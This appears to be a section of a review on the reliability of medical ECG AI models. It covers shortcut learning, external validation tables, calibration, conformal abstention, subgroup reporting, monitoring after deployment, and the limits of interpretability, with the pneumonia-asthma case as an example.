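ECG models can recognise a patient's age, sex and identity. Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, showed that a network could also identify Black patients from their ECGs with an AUROC of 0.84. They then tested a separate network that detects a weak ventricle, and its AUROC was at least 0.93 in every racial and ethnic group they tested. These subgroup results gave no sign that the information about race in the signal distorted the diagnosis.

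The ECG-JEPA transformer is more concerning. Its representation grouped recordings by dataset far more than by atrial fibrillation, and in *Looking Beyond Accuracy* it was also the worst of the models tested at detecting the condition. On the largest sample from a Brazilian collection, classifiers trained on its representation had an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.96 for both ECG-FM, another transformer, and ECGFounder, a convolutional network. These results are consistent with ECG-JEPA retaining details of the recording at the expense of the rhythm, but the researchers did not remove those details to see whether detection improved.

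Outside data can reveal a failure that remains unexplained. The review of clinical applications gives results for a model that predicts death within five years:

| Population | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that developed the model | 0.831 | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| CODE-15%, Brazil | 0.803 | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.731 | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| UK Biobank | 0.654 | 82.0% | 32.8% |

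In UK Biobank, a large British research study, the model flagged about two-thirds of the people who survived. Sensitivity rose as specificity fell, so scores had apparently shifted upwards for nearly everyone. Different ECG machines or the age of the volunteers could have caused this. Each cause would need a different fix, but we can't tell them apart from the table.

### Calibration, abstention, subgroups and monitoring

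A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens to patients:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{predicted risk} = r) = r$$

Among patients to whom it gives a 20 percent risk of a weak ventricle, about 20 percent should have one. AUROC does not measure this, because halving every prediction would leave the ranking unchanged. A hospital can compare predictions with its own patients' results and correct them:

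$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ is the corrected one. The logit is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, $a$ moves all the risks up or down, and $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together. The correction could stop the mortality model from flagging so many healthy volunteers. But it keeps patients in the same order of risk as long as $b$ is positive, so the AUROC would still be 0.654.

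Calibration does not detect shortcuts either. A model that relies on the hum from the ambulance machines could be perfectly calibrated in the hospital where that hum accompanies heart attacks.

Developers can also let a model abstain when it is uncertain. One way to do this is conformal prediction:

1. Take $n$ ECGs with known diagnoses that the model has not trained on. For each, calculate $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
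2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and sort the values of $s$. The cutoff $q$ is the value at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 ECGs and an error rate of 10 percent, it is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis with a probability of at least $1-q$. If more than one remains, the software abstains and a doctor reads the trace unaided.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. A patient with a 95 percent probability of infarction gets one answer, but a patient with a 60 percent probability gets no single answer, because the probabilities of infarction (60 percent) and no infarction (40 percent) both exceed 30 percent.

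If new patients resemble the 99, the diagnoses kept will include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time, on average. Accuracy may still be below 90 percent among patients who get a single answer, and the guarantee could fail with a new ECG machine. Abstention works best for borderline cases. It would not help with the hum, because a model that relies on a strong shortcut gives its wrong answers high confidence.

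Subgroup reporting means giving sensitivity, specificity and calibration separately for groups such as women, older patients or users of one type of machine. Shaulian and colleagues cite a European study in which a model for detecting weak ventricles performed worse in patients with fast heart rates, atrial fibrillation or wide QRS complexes. A doctor who knows this can give less weight to the model's output when the QRS complex is wide.

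Small groups limit how much such reports can show. If a model detects 16 of 20 affected patients in one group, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. It also matters how large a difference still counts as equal performance. The transformer behind HEART-AI had true and false positive rates that differed by less than 10 percentage points between age and sex groups, which its developers call minimal. A false positive rate of 5 percent in men and 14 percent in women would fall within that limit. Nobody can report results for a group that the records do not identify, such as patients whose ECG came from a humming machine.

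Monitoring can catch changes that happen after deployment. If the share of flagged patients doubles in the week a hospital replaces its ECG machines, staff can investigate before any diagnoses come back. Measuring accuracy is harder because patients the model does not flag are less likely to have a scan. In EAGLE's intervention group, about half of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram, but only about 17 percent of the others did. A hospital that relied on those scans would learn far more about false alarms than about missed cases.

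A successful alert can make a model look worse. If the model correctly predicts that a patient will die without treatment, and the alert leads to treatment that saves the patient, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records.

### Failures that tests leave unexplained

| Failure | Check most likely to find it | What could still need interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are too high at a new hospital | Calibration on local patients | Why the scores shifted |
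| The trace is noisy or the case borderline | Abstention | Confident mistakes |
| The model misses more disease in one group | Subgroup reporting | Groups that nobody recorded |
| A new machine changes the alerts | Monitoring | Which part of the signal caused the change |
| The model relies on one hospital's equipment | Testing at outside hospitals | What the shortcut is |
| Every test hospital shares the shortcut | None of these reliably | The shortcut itself |

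Interpretability may also fail at these tasks. For example, a feature dictionary can spread a shortcut over many features. But interpretability can point an auditor to a suspicious part of the signal, which the auditor can then alter to check whether the prediction changes.

A model can also be accurate at every hospital and still be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A rule-based model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

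The project's neural network was more accurate than the rules, and tests on existing records would have supported using it. The team decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or similar ones, without anyone being able to see them in the network.

If patients with pacemakers survive longer because cardiologists follow them closely, an ECG model that predicts death might lower its risk score whenever it detects a pacemaker spike. These patients would then get fewer warnings than they need. A randomised trial of the model's alerts could still find fewer deaths overall, because most patients have no pacemaker. Subgroup results would reveal the problem only if someone analysed patients with pacemakers separately. An auditor who found a feature in the model that responded to the spike and lowered the score would have a reason to run that analysis.
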